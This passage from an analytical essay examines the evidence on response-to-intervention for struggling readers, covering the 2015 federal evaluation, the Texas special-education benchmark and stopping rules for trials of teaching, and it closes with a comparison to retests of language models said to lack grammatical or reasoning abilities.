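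Stability is an advantage, since a diagnosis that disappears within a year is not much use to a child. But a stable criterion can still be wrong, and a cut-off at the 25th percentile flags far more children than are thought to have a disability. That cut-off seems better suited to deciding who gets extra teaching than to making a diagnosis.

Barth and colleagues also suggest that a group of experts with several sources of information might decide more reliably than any formula. The law requires roughly this of school teams, but when Barth and colleagues wrote in 2008, nobody had tested how often two such groups would agree about the same child.

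## The 2015 federal evaluation: what schools delivered under the name of intervention

A school that applies any of these criteria assumes that the child received the intervention. The most comprehensive federal evaluation of RTI suggests that schools should check that it was delivered. *Evaluation of Response to Intervention Practices for Elementary School Reading* (Balu, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) covered reading in grades 1 to 3 at 146 elementary schools in 13 states during the 2011–12 school year.

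These schools had adopted RTI on their own and reported at least three years' experience with it. The evaluators chose schools that said they had at least three tiers, screened every child at least twice a year, used data to place children in Tiers 2 and 3, and monitored the progress of those reading below grade level. Of the chosen schools, 86% said they had fully implemented RTI in reading, compared with 56% of a representative sample of schools in the same states.

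Unlike in most earlier studies, researchers in the evaluation did not train the staff or supervise the lessons. Balu and colleagues counted 27 studies since 1999 of extra help for struggling readers. They note that most such studies involved fewer than 100 pupils in a handful of schools, under the researchers' close control. This research supported small-group help, most strongly in first grade. The evaluation tested whether experienced schools could get similar results on their own.

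### Comparing children on either side of a cut-off

The evaluators could not choose at random which children got help, because the schools were already giving it to those who scored below a cut-off on a screening test each autumn. Instead they used regression discontinuity, which compares children just below the cut-off with children just above it. If the cut-off is 20, a child who scores 19 reads about as well as one who scores 21, and which side she falls on may depend on how well she slept. If only the children below the cut-off get help, a later difference between these two groups is probably due to the help.

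In an invented school, children who score below 20 in autumn get extra lessons, and everyone takes a longer reading test in spring:

| Autumn score | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra lessons | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Average spring score | 58 | 59 | 60 | 61 | 60 | 61 | 62 | 63 |

The children who scored 19 and 21 both finish at 61, but without the lessons, the child who started 2 points behind should have finished about 2 points behind. To allow for this difference in starting scores, researchers fit one line to the scores on each side of the cut-off and compare the lines at the cut-off. At an autumn score of 20, the left-hand line is at 62 and the right-hand line is at 60, so the lessons added 2 points.

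Schools don't follow their cut-offs exactly. Suppose 80% of the children just below the cut-off get the lessons, and so do 20% of those just above it. Scoring just below the cut-off then raises a child's chance of getting the lessons by only 60 percentage points, so the gap in scores at the cut-off shrinks to 1.2 points. Dividing 1.2 by 0.6 recovers the lessons' 2-point effect. Balu and colleagues likewise report the effect of being assigned to Tier 2 or 3, as well as the effect of scoring below the cut-off.

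### The results

The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations, with intervals calculated from the p-values. For example, the first effect has a p-value of .002, which puts it about 3.1 standard errors from zero, so its standard error is about 0.055.

| Grade and test | Effect | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1, comprehensive reading | −0.17 | .002 | −0.28 to −0.06 |
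| Grade 1, reading single words quickly | −0.11 | .057 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Grade 2, reading single words quickly | +0.10 | .084 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| Grade 3, state reading test | −0.01 | .823 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

First-graders near the cut-off whom schools assigned to intervention did worse on the comprehensive test than they would have done without it. Balu and colleagues estimated the loss at about a tenth of a year's learning. Running four tests raises the odds of a chance finding, but this result is unlikely to be one because it would be significant even at a threshold four times as strict as the usual .05.

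None of the effects in grades 2 and 3 was statistically significant. The grade 2 result is compatible with either no effect or a worthwhile gain of 0.2, while the grade 3 estimate is close enough to zero to make a large effect in either direction unlikely.

Results also varied between schools by more than chance would explain. On the comprehensive test in grade 1, the estimated effect was negative in 81 schools (significantly in 15) and positive in 38 (significantly in 4). If intervention had no effect anywhere, roughly 3 of the 119 schools would show a significant gain by chance, and roughly 3 a significant loss. The 15 significant losses are therefore hard to attribute to chance, and the 4 significant gains are weak evidence that any particular school had found a method that worked.

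The method has a weakness when effects are small. If the true relation between autumn and spring scores is a curve, straight lines can be slightly off at the cut-off, and an error of a few hundredths of a standard deviation matters much more for an effect of 0.17 than for one of 0.8. In *Asymdystopia*, Deke, Wei and Kautz (2021) examine the potential for bias in rigorous studies that look for small effects, and cite this evaluation as an example. Such an error could shift the grade 1 estimate, but it would have to be large to hide a substantial benefit.

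### What the children received

A regression discontinuity study measures the effect of being assigned to intervention. If children on both sides of the cutoff get much the same teaching, the measured effect will be near zero, however good the teaching is. The schools' survey answers suggest that this partly explains the evaluation's results.

In grade 1, 55% of the schools gave intervention only to groups reading below grade level. The other 45% also gave it to at least some groups reading at or above grade level. The table shows how many minutes a week staff said each kind of group received. "Small groups in class" are part of the ordinary reading lesson.

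| Schools | Kind of teaching | At or above grade level | Below grade level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention below grade level only | Small groups in class | 62 | 89 |
| | Intervention | none | 167 |
| Intervention at all levels | Small groups in class | 100 | 140 |
| | Intervention | 160 | 155 |

In the second kind of school, weaker readers had no more intervention time than stronger ones, and their intervention groups were only 1.5 children smaller. In the first kind, weaker readers had nearly three hours of intervention a week that other groups did not. It is unclear how much of this was additional reading time, because about two thirds of all the schools held at least some intervention during the ordinary reading lesson. A child who left that lesson for half an hour of phonics missed half an hour of other reading instruction.

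In *Evaluation of RTI Practices for Elementary School Reading*, the psychologist Jack Fletcher (2015) centres his commentary on what he regards as the most important rule of RTI, that intervention should supplement class teaching and not replace it. He argues that many of the schools broke this rule. He also points out that classroom teachers gave much of the help, whereas trained specialists gave it in most successful trials. He thinks the study shows that schools find RTI hard to carry out without outside support, not that RTI is ineffective.

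His main points about delivery are fair, but some of his details are not. He writes that children below the cut-off got about six extra minutes, which was not a significant difference. This seems to refer to the schools that gave intervention at all levels, but the evaluation's figures for those schools show children below the cut-off getting slightly less, 155 minutes against 160. He leaves out the 167 minutes in the other schools. He also says that 59% of the treatment group received help only within Tier 1, but 59% is the share of all first-graders whose highest tier was Tier 1.

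Fletcher goes too far in saying that the design's assumptions failed because so many comparison children received intervention. Helping children on both sides of the cutoff shrinks the difference being measured, but the study still compares similar children and shows what placement in Tier 2 did for them in these schools.

Poor delivery doesn't fully explain the results either. If the problem was that intervention replaced class teaching, or that stronger readers got it too, schools that avoided these practices should have had better results. Balu and colleagues found that neither practice was significantly associated with effects on the comprehensive test in grade 1. This is a weak test, since each school's effect is imprecise and the schools themselves reported their practices. But the practices were also similar across grades, and only first-graders lost ground. On the same test of single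 words, the grade 1 and grade 2 effects differ by 0.21, or about 2.6 standard errors. Perhaps missing the class lesson does more harm in first grade, when children are learning to decode, but nobody has tested this with these data.

Balu and colleagues suggest three other possible causes: schools picked the wrong children, gave children lessons that did not suit their needs, or failed to align the intervention with class teaching. Picking the wrong children would do harm if they missed something more useful, though the extra phonics itself should leave them no worse off. Karen Wixson, a literacy researcher at the University of North Carolina Greensboro, raises that possibility in *Study*, an *Education Week* article on the findings (Sparks, 2015). She worries that children who spend class time on a few basic skills miss the broader practice that lets them put those skills together.

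Annette Sisler, an Oregon principal, later saw what poor alignment can look like when she followed several pupils through a school day (Peak, 2025, *Lawsuit saves massive reading experiment*). One first-grader had three different phonics lessons, which would appear on a timetable as a great deal of help. She did well in the lesson with her whole class, looked confused in the small-group lesson, and became so frustrated in the special education lesson that she kicked another pupil.

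### Whether this was really RTI

Fred Doolittle, one of the evaluators, anticipated the objection that the schools were doing RTI wrongly. He told Sparks that the findings show "what RTI looks like when it plays out in daily life". Douglas and Lynn Fuchs of Vanderbilt University, long-time proponents of RTI, made a version of this objection in *Critique of the National Evaluation of Response to Intervention* (2017). They argue that the evaluators defined their task too narrowly, that schools designated children for intensive help without necessarily giving it, and that many of the 146 schools did not conduct RTI in a way that research supports.

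Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A legislator deciding whether to promote RTI needs to know what ordinary schools will do with it, so Doolittle's answer is the relevant one. A researcher who wants to know whether well-run tiers help children learn to read can't find out from schools that did not run them well.

But this defence lets supporters of RTI blame every bad result on the school, in which case no evaluation could ever count against the approach. Kavale and colleagues made a similar complaint about schools, which they said can blame every failure under RTI on the child. Supporters can avoid the problem by setting a standard for good delivery in advance and measuring delivery separately from the children's results. In the 2015 evaluation, the schools had described themselves as experienced, and most of the doubts about their practice came after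 the results were known.

Interviewed for the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center's *RTI is getting a bad rap, say education researchers*, Douglas Fuchs calls the evaluation's methods "fundamentally flawed" and says that its data on implementation are easier to interpret than its reading results. Schools supplied the implementation data themselves, while researchers gave the reading tests in grade 1, but schools have little reason to invent departures from good practice. A school's report that it gives intervention during the class lesson is therefore probably true, though its report that it has "fully implemented" RTI deserves less trust.

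The Fuchses conclude that three tiers may be too complicated for many schools, and that two might be easier to run properly. *Toward More Effective Tiered Systems* (2017), which draws on two decades of supporting RTI in schools, instead recommends checking whether a school is ready and then coaching its staff. The evaluation doesn't show which remedy works better, because it did not compare simpler systems with complex ones, or coached schools with uncoached ones.

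### Children near the line and children far below it

The reading results apply only to children near the cut-off, and in these schools the cut-off was high. In the autumn, schools placed 25% of first-graders in Tier 2 and 16% in Tier 3. If a school put the lowest-scoring 41% into intervention, a child at the cut-off would score only about a quarter of a standard deviation below the school's average, and few people would suspect a learning disability.

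Fletcher infers from the same figures that either class teaching was weak or the cut-offs were wrong. If 40% of children need extra help, the first remedy is probably better lessons for everyone. If some of them don't need it, helping them leaves specialists with less time for the children who do.

The evaluation is direct evidence about where to put the cut-off. First-graders just below the line would on average have read slightly better without being assigned to intervention, so these schools could have lowered their cut-offs a little and spent the time on weaker readers. Balu and colleagues warn against concluding that intensive help is ineffective for the children most at risk. A child at the 5th percentile may gain a great deal from lessons that waste the time of a child at the 40th. This method can't measure that gain, because her school had no similar child who went without help.

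*Too Much, Too Soon?* (2017), a commentary by Russell Gersten (one of the evaluators) and two colleagues, uses controlled trials of reading interventions to address some of the questions the evaluation left open. These trials can include much weaker readers, because researchers can randomly assign some of those readers to a different kind of help. Their limitation is that the lessons are usually better supervised than those an ordinary school provides.

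### Fidelity

Fidelity means delivering an intervention as designed. It has several components, and a school can do well on one while failing on another. The table lists four of them, how each is usually measured, and what information the evaluation collected.

| Component | How to measure it | In the 2015 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Content: did the lesson cover what it should? | An observer ticks off the planned steps | Staff reported which skills their groups worked on |
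| Amount: how much teaching did the child get? | Logs of sessions held, minutes taught and attendance | Staff reported weekly minutes for each group |
| Quality: how well did the teacher teach? | A trained observer rates pace, clarity and correction of mistakes | Staff reported who taught the group and their specialisation |
| Engagement: did the child take part? | An observer notes at regular intervals whether the child is on task | No measure |

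Finn, a hypothetical second-grader, is due to have 30 minutes of small-group help four times a week for 12 weeks, a total of 48 sessions and 24 hours. The school cancels 10 sessions for assemblies, testing and staff absence, and Finn misses 6 more through illness. The remaining 32 start late and last 22 minutes each, so he receives just under 12 hours. An observer finds that the teacher covers three quarters of the planned steps and that Finn pays attention 80% of the time. He therefore spends about nine hours paying attention to an incomplete version of the programme.

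If a survey asked Finn's teacher what his group receives, she would probably answer in good faith "30 minutes, four times a week", because that is the timetable. Self-report is weak partly because people want to look competent, but also because teachers tend to remember the plan and don't keep count of lost minutes. General questions make self-report less reliable still. The evaluation's survey defined RTI as a "multistep approach" to providing early and increasingly intensive help with monitoring, and a school could honestly say it had fully implemented that while doing much of it badly.

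The evaluators selected schools that were screening all children at least twice a year by 2009–10, but only 83% of these schools reported doing so in the 2011–12 survey. Either about one school in six had dropped a basic part of RTI within two years, or some of the answers were wrong.

Even the evaluation's more detailed results describe groups, not individual children. The evaluators knew which tier a school had recorded for each child, but not how many sessions the child had attended. The statistical correction for schools that ignored their cut-offs does not solve this, because it uses the recorded tier. If a school placed 20 children in Tier 2 and then cancelled half the lessons, all 20 still counted as assigned to Tier 2.

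Observation can also mislead, because teachers may prepare more carefully when they expect a visitor, and an observer who comes twice sees a small fraction of the lessons. The Albany team reduced both problems by taping every session and reviewing a random tenth. Few schools could do the same, but any school can keep an attendance log, and Finn's school would have learned from one that he got half the planned time. Even model RTI sites studied for the federal government had no specific fidelity data.

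### What non-response means when the lessons did not happen

Suppose Finn still reads poorly after his 12 weeks, and the school's team meets to consider whether he has a learning disability. According to his file, he received a research-based Tier 2 intervention and did not respond. The team can conclude only that he did not catch up after about half the intended hours and part of the programme. If the school had cancelled every session, the second test would repeat the first, and the team could learn nothing from his low score about how he responds to teaching.

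Only a negative result from intervention depends on proof that the sessions were delivered. If Finn had caught up despite the missed sessions, the team could still conclude that he was able to learn to read without years of special teaching. A school short of time could therefore save its most careful fidelity checks for the children who are not progressing, and complete them before making any decision about those children.

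Schools in the evaluation often made such decisions. About half of the first-graders who began the year in Tier 2 had left it by winter, some for Tier 1 and some for the more intensive Tier 3. A move to Tier 3 does little harm if it brings better lessons. But if the team later treats the whole sequence as evidence of a disability, it is assuming that the autumn Tier 2 lessons were good, and the evaluation gives no reason to think they helped on average.

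High fidelity would not be enough either, because a teacher can faithfully deliver a programme that doesn't work. The team would still have to compare Finn's progress with that of the other children in his group.

### The trial that was meant to follow

In 2018 the Institute of Education Sciences, the Department of Education's research arm, commissioned a trial that could answer several of the objections to the 2015 evaluation. The trial tested multi-tiered systems of support for reading (MTSS-R), a newer name for much the same tiered approach. According to the institute's *Impact Evaluation of Training in Multi-Tiered Systems of Support for Reading*, researchers randomly assigned about 140 schools either to continue as usual or to adopt one of two versions of MTSS-R, with training and support for staff. The training was for teachers in grades 1 and 2 and ran for three school years, from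 2021–22 to 2023–24.

The two versions differ in how they connect the extra lessons to class teaching, one of the suspected faults in 2015. In one version, small groups learn the class material in advance, while in the other they follow a separate curriculum suited to their needs. Researchers surveyed staff and observed class lessons and small groups, so they should be able to test whether schools that followed their version more closely had better results. They also planned to study how each version affected how many children schools identified for special education.

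In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the contract. Peak reports that the results were a few months away and that researchers had spent 93% of the $41 million budget. Two research associations sued, and in June the administration's lawyers said it would reinstate the study. Work resumed in August 2025 under a contract that runs to November 2028. By then, layoffs had cut the institute to a tenth of its former size. It had published no findings from the study by December 2026.

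There is already some evidence on one of the two versions, Enhanced Core Reading Instruction. Sisler's school in Oregon adopted it, and the share of its second-graders struggling with fluency fell from 43% in autumn to 8% in spring. Without a comparison school, we can't tell how much of that drop came from the programme rather than from a year of growth and other changes. An earlier randomised trial at the University of Oregon is better evidence. The Institute of Education Sciences reports that first-grade teachers received two years of training and coaching, and children in the programme's Tier 2 groups made more progress than children in the usual Tier 2 groups. A later replication with 757 first-graders met the highest standard for research design in a federal review, the What Works Clearinghouse's *A Conceptual Replication Study of the Enhanced Core Reading Instruction MTSS-Reading Model*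 (2026).

The Oregon study compared two kinds of Tier 2, and a child in either would have had "Tier 2 intervention" in her file. Children in the usual groups made less progress on average, so some of those who failed there would probably have learned enough in the other groups.

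## When the requirement delays help: the federal warning of 2011 and the Texas findings of 2018

A school that doubts its own teaching has good reason to give a struggling child another round of lessons before evaluating her for a disability. But if she has a disability, each extra round delays the help she needs. RTI has no built-in limit on the number of rounds, and by 2011 federal officials were hearing that some districts used it as a reason not to evaluate children.

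### The 2011 memorandum

The Office of Special Education Programs (OSEP) is the part of the Department of Education that oversees the special education law. Its director, Musgrove (2011), in *A Response to Intervention (RTI) Process Cannot Be Used to Delay-Deny*, told the states that districts may not use RTI to delay or deny the evaluation of a child they suspect of having a disability. This memorandum, known as OSEP 11-07, relies on a duty called "child find", under which each state must identify, locate and evaluate all children with disabilities who need special education. It sets out how an evaluation should proceed:

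1. A parent may request an evaluation at any time.
2. If the district agrees that the child may have a disability, it must ask for the parents' informed consent within a reasonable period.
3. The district then has 60 days from receiving consent to complete the evaluation, unless the state sets its own limit.
4. If the district does not suspect a disability, it may refuse, but it must explain its reasons in writing. The parents can challenge the refusal at a hearing or complain to the state.

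A district may not reject a referral because the child has not been through RTI.

Only the third step has a time limit in days. At the fourth step, a district can still refuse on the grounds that the child is making progress. That could be said of most children, although it sounds like a judgement about the individual child rather than about procedure. Even the slowest quarter of the tutored children in Albany learned to read 17 more words in a semester.

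OSEP extended the rule to preschool children in a 2016 memorandum, *A Response to Intervention Process Cannot Be Used to Delay-Deny an Evaluation* (Ryder, 2016). It reissued both documents in 2023, according to Virginia's schools superintendent in *Response to Intervention/Multi-Tiered System of Supports May Not Be Used to Delay* (Coons, 2023). Tennessee's *5 Tips for Avoiding Procedural Violations within RTI2* warns staff against telling parents that a child "has to go through RTI first" or that "we don't have enough data points". These repeated warnings suggest that schools kept using RTI to delay evaluations, though they don't show how often.

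### The Texas benchmark

In 2004 the Texas Education Agency began monitoring the share of each district's pupils in special education. A district with 8.5% or less got the best score, and one with more than 15% got the worst. The agency later told federal officials that only the worst score could by itself trigger state intervention. So 8.5% was formally a benchmark, though the Associated Press (2018) and others described it as a cap.

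After the *Houston Chronicle* published an investigation in September 2016, federal officials held public meetings in five cities, collected 423 online comments and visited 12 districts. In January 2018, the U.S. Department of Education (2018) concluded that Texas had broken federal law by failing to ensure that districts found and evaluated all children with disabilities. The share of Texas pupils in special education had fallen from 11.6% in 2004 to 8.6% in 2016.

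Over roughly the same period, the number of pupils in special education fell by 32,000 while total enrolment grew by a million. If the share had stayed at its 2003–04 level, about 150,000 more pupils would have been in special education by 2016–17. Nobody knows what the right share was, so the 150,000 is not a count of children wrongly refused.

The best evidence about the benchmark comes from the districts themselves. One district's plan gave "decreased SPED representation" (fewer pupils in special education) as its goal for 2011–12. In another, the superintendent told federal officials that he "leans on the administrators" when the numbers are too high, because the school board leans on him. That district's share of pupils in special education fell from 12.5% in 2005 to 7.8% in 2016. The officials found no evidence that these districts had been labelling children wrongly, which would have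 been a legitimate reason to bring the numbers down.

### What the benchmark did and what RTI did

The benchmark gave administrators a reason to want fewer children in special education, while RTI delayed evaluations by giving teachers something else to do with children they might otherwise have referred.

Teachers and parents in Texas generally believed that a child had to complete every tier before a referral, although the state's written guidance correctly stated that this wasn't required. Staff were often unsure how long a child should stay in a tier, and teachers could not always define how much progress was enough to leave one. Schools could turn down a teacher's referral because the child had not finished the tiers. Some staff suspected a disability but made no referral because the child was already getting help through RTI. Staff did make exceptions for "visible disabilities", such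 as blindness. The delays therefore mostly affected children whose main sign of disability was that they weren't learning.

One family moved to Texas with evaluation results from another state. The parent reported that the district delayed a new evaluation for three and a half years so that the child could have ten minutes of intervention a day. When the district evaluated the child, it found the child eligible for special education. Ten minutes a day comes to about 12 hours in 15 weeks, roughly a third of what the Albany tutors provided in the same time. Over three and a half school years it comes to about 100 hours, which is more than the Albany children received in their first semester, but the child never had an intensive trial of teaching.

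Two other programmes delayed evaluations in much the same way. Section 504, a law against disability discrimination, entitles children to aids and services that schools often provide in ordinary classes. The number of Texas pupils receiving them rose from about 55,000 in 2004 to 132,000 in 2011–12, partly because Congress had broadened the definition of disability. About 141,000 pupils were receiving dyslexia services through a separate state programme, but only a fifth of them were in special education, and some staff believed that dyslexia alone did not justify a special education evaluation.

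Nobody can say how much of the decline each of these caused. The Department attributed the whole fall from 11.6% to 8.6% to the benchmark, but it also listed RTI, Section 504 and the dyslexia programme as contributors. It did not compare Texas with similar states that had no benchmark. The evidence about RTI comes from interviews and from parents who volunteered their stories, and the two sometimes conflict. School staff said they referred a child whenever a parent asked, while parents described difficulty getting an evaluation even after asking.

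The benchmark could have reduced special education numbers without RTI, since one district planned to do so through Section 504 and a central review of every referral. RTI can also delay evaluations where there is no benchmark, as the warnings to other states suggest. Abolishing the benchmark would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

### What Texas had to do, and where it is now

Education Week reported that state officials at first denied the benchmark had kept any child from getting services. In 2017 the legislature banned such benchmarks. It also required schools to tell parents when a child is receiving intervention, what it consists of and how long they expect it to last.

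After the federal findings, Governor Greg Abbott gave the Texas Education Agency seven days to write a corrective plan. The Department of Education required Texas to find and evaluate the children whom schools should have referred, and to consider extra services for those it identified late. The state also had to explain to staff and parents how RTI, Section 504 and the dyslexia programme differ from special education, and to monitor what districts did. In October 2018 the Department added demands, including close monitoring of a sample of districts (Education Week, 2018).

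Two years later the Texas Education Agency maintained that it had fully addressed every finding. That same month, federal monitors concluded that the agency had completed only one item of its own plan, according to the U.S. Department of Education (2023). In October 2021 the Department placed special conditions on the state's federal special education grant because of continuing problems with the dyslexia programme. It removed them in June 2023, after Texas had revised its dyslexia handbook and trained every district on the changes.

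The share of Texas pupils in special education has since risen from 9.2% in 2017–18 to 15.5% in 2024–25 (Texas Education Agency's *Special Education Enrollment*) and 16.7%, or 911,342 pupils, in 2025–26 (Texas Education Agency's *Enrollment in Texas Public Schools, 2025-26* (2026)). Some of the latest increase may come from children moving out of Section 504 programmes, which lost about 18,000 pupils in the last year while special education gained about 55,000. The state now also pays schools an extra $1,000 for each initial evaluation, so they have a financial reason to evaluate more children.

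Texas gives districts 45 school days to complete an evaluation. The Texas Education Agency's *State Performance Plan / Annual Performance Report* (2026) shows that districts met the state's deadlines for 98.4% of 170,112 evaluations in 2024–25. Districts most often blamed staff shortages for the late ones. In 2026 the state received the federal rating "Meets Requirements".

But the 45 days begin only when the school receives a parent's signed consent. A child who spent two years in RTI before anyone asked for consent counts as evaluated on time if the school then finishes within the limit. Texas schools now identify many more children for special education, but that growth doesn't show how long those children waited or whether each diagnosis is right. In June 2026 the Trump administration announced that the Department of Health and Human Services would take over federal oversight of special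 education (KRGV's *Trump ramps up Education Department's dismantling with changes on special education* (2026)).

### "Watch them fail"

Two years before the OSEP memorandum, the psychologist Cecil Reynolds and the physician Sally Shaywitz argued that RTI was replacing the "wait to fail" of the discrepancy method with "watch them fail". They feared that under RTI a child would get lessons that didn't help while staff recorded her lack of progress. They wanted a comprehensive assessment before any intervention, and they opposed using RTI to decide who qualifies for special education. The RTI Action Network's *Response to Reynolds and Shaywitz* grants that some of their concerns are legitimate, but objects that they put too much faith in failed policies and pay too little attention to places where RTI works.

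Parents can request a special education evaluation at any time, which is the usual legal reply to the "watch them fail" criticism. But some Texas parents who thought they had requested one instead got a review of their child's progress in RTI. The right mainly protects children whose parents know about it and can tell an evaluation from a progress review. Other children depend on their school to refer them.

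Reynolds and Shaywitz's remedy, a comprehensive assessment before any extra teaching, has problems too. It can't show how the child responds to good lessons, and she goes without help if the school waits for the results.

### A trial of waiting against immediate help

Schools can reduce the harm from delay by starting extra lessons immediately, whatever they decide about evaluation. Al Otaiba, Connor and colleagues (2014), in *To Wait in Tier 1 or Intervene Immediately*, tested this with 522 first-graders in 34 classrooms at 10 schools. In "typical RTI", children began in Tier 1, and the researchers waited to see how they responded before giving them extra lessons. In "dynamic RTI", children whose first screening showed a need for Tier 2 or Tier 3 went straight there. The extra lessons in the two conditions differed only in when they began.

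The overall effect favoured immediate help by 0.36 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average child in the waiting condition to about the 64th percentile of that group. Children in dynamic RTI had an advantage from the start, and it grew during the year. Those who received Tier 2 or Tier 3 help also finished with significantly higher reading scores than pupils in the waiting condition.

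The trial is good evidence for starting extra lessons early, at least when researchers help to organise them. But in the 2015 federal evaluation, first-graders just below their schools' cut-offs did worse when the schools assigned them to intervention, so starting early doesn't make up for poor lessons or a badly chosen cut-off. Because the trial compared starting times for help, not for diagnosis, a school can act on its findings without deciding whether any child has a disability.

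### A workable stopping rule

A school needs to decide in advance when a trial of teaching will end. *Translating Interdisciplinary Research on Language Learning into Identifying Specific Learning Disabilities* reports that there is no evidence-based standard for how long a lack of response must last before it indicates a disability. Any fixed period is therefore partly a convention, but statistics can help a school choose one. If a child's weekly reading scores typically fall 6 words above or below a straight trend line, the standard error of her estimated weekly gain is about 0.7 words after 10 weeks, 0.2 after 20 and 0.1 after 30. Extending the trial from 10 weeks to 20 makes the estimate much more precise, but another ten weeks adds far less.

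The school also needs to set the amount of teaching, because ten minutes a day for years can look like a long trial. *Predicting response to early reading intervention for children at risk for dyslexia* describes a first-grade programme of 76 sessions over 19 weeks, taught in groups of at most five. If a school plans a programme like this and records attendance, its team can tell whether the child received the intended lessons.

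A school should be able to evaluate a child while the lessons continue. Grace, an invented first-grader in Texas, starts that programme in the autumn. After ten weeks she is falling further behind her group, so the school asks for consent from her parents, who sign that week. The school then has 45 school days, or nine full weeks, to finish the evaluation. It is due just as the lessons end, so the team can consider both sets of evidence together. If her parents had asked in the first week, the school could have evaluated her then and continued the lessons.

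Grace should not have to wait for a diagnosis before getting more help, either. *Response-To-Intervention in Finland and the United States* describes a proposal by the researcher Donald Compton and colleagues to screen children several times near the beginning of first grade, to spare them 10 to 30 weeks of intervention that the school could have predicted would not be enough. If Grace's early results suggest that Tier 2 won't be enough, she can move to Tier 3 at once.

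The hardest case is when a school cancels half the sessions. If it extends the trial until Grace has had all 76 sessions, she waits longer because of the school's own failure. If it stops on schedule, her team, like Finn's, can't treat her low scores as a failure to respond. It would be better to complete the evaluation on time and use whatever other evidence it provides. If the team still can't decide, the school should provide the missing lessons by a new fixed date and continue her extra help until then.

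## Language models said to lack an ability, then tested again

Researchers have retested language models after several well-known reports that the models could not do something. A retest can take only days, whereas a school that doubts the result of a failed teaching trial may need another term to run a better one.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish performance (how well a system does on a task) from competence (its capacity to do the task under ideal conditions). A student may fail an exam through anxiety despite knowing the material, or pass by cheating without knowing it. They argue that people who test language models often apply this distinction to successes, suspecting a trick, but seldom to failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to both.

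A better score on a retest is ambiguous too. Suppose a child does badly at reading words aloud. If the examiner explains the instructions again and she then reads the words, the help revealed an ability she already had. If the examiner sounds out the first half of each word, he has done part of the reading for her. If he reads the words aloud and asks her to point to matching pictures, she may do well, but the task no longer tests reading.

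### Nested grammar

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one subject and its verb (man, holds) sit inside another pair (keys, are). Linguists call this structure nested, and many regard the ability to process it as central to human language.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested this ability in Transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022). They gave each model the beginning of a sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right and wrong forms of the next verb. The best English models made almost no errors when the inner subject and verb were adjacent ("the man holds"), but did worse than chance on some sentences when three words came between them ("the man near the cabinet holds").

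Guessing would get half the verbs right, so a score below chance means a model consistently preferred the wrong one. The hardest pattern was plural, singular, plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets". The correct verb is "holds", but the models tended to prefer "hold", which agrees with "keys" and "cabinets". All four of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, released in 2019, failed on this pattern. An earlier version of the paper reported the same finding under a more definite title, *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021).

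The evidence about humans came from a separate experiment in Italian with 61 psychology students, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020). Each student read 540 sentences over two sessions and had to spot the errors. Each session began with 40 practice sentences, and the students learned after every sentence whether they had answered correctly. Even so, they were only just better than chance on the hardest nested verbs (p = .028).

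The models had none of the instructions, practice or feedback that the people received. Lampinen pointed out this difference in 2024 and ran a new test, which *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes. He used two sizes of a model called Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and put two or eight example sentences before each test sentence. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people and beat them on the more complex sentences. The larger model beat people on almost every kind of nested sentence. Eight examples improved both models significantly. The two-example prompt contained less information than the instructions the people had received.

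Two sentences are far too few to teach a model English grammar, so the examples probably revealed an ability that was already there. If the examples had shared the test sentence's pattern of singular and plural nouns, the model could have copied the verb form from them. But Millière and Rathkopf report that the models also did well on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen, which copying would not easily explain.

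The retest is weaker evidence about the original models because Chinchilla is newer and larger than GPT-2, so some of the improvement may come from the model rather than the prompt. Similarly, a school would not conclude much about a seven-year-old from a lesson that worked for a ten-year-old. The gain from two examples to eight is stronger evidence that examples help, because it comes from comparing each model with itself.

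The problem was that the models lacked context, not how they were originally scored. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, found that comparing probabilities often gives a model better results than asking it which of two sentences is correct. The older models still fail without context, but that failure only shows which verb they predict when the prompt doesn't indicate that the task is about grammar.

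Some conditions favoured the models, though. The students saw each sentence one word at a time, at two words a second, and could not look back, whereas a Transformer has access to all the earlier words. Lappin thinks this kind of access helps to explain why models now beat people on such sentences. So a model and a person with the same score may have reached it in different ways.

### Accuracy that fell to zero

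In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) made a much broader claim. They tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, on puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. They concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

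The best known of their puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the third peg, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

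moves for n discs = 2 × (moves for n − 1 discs) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The models had to write out every move. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and allowed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt. Claude solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, and fell to zero with more. Near that point the models also began to write less working, although they were well below the token limit.

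The same thing happened in the other puzzles, sometimes much sooner. In the river-crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Most models failed with only three pairs, a version that takes 11 moves to solve.

### The objections

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the failures came from the design of the tests. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

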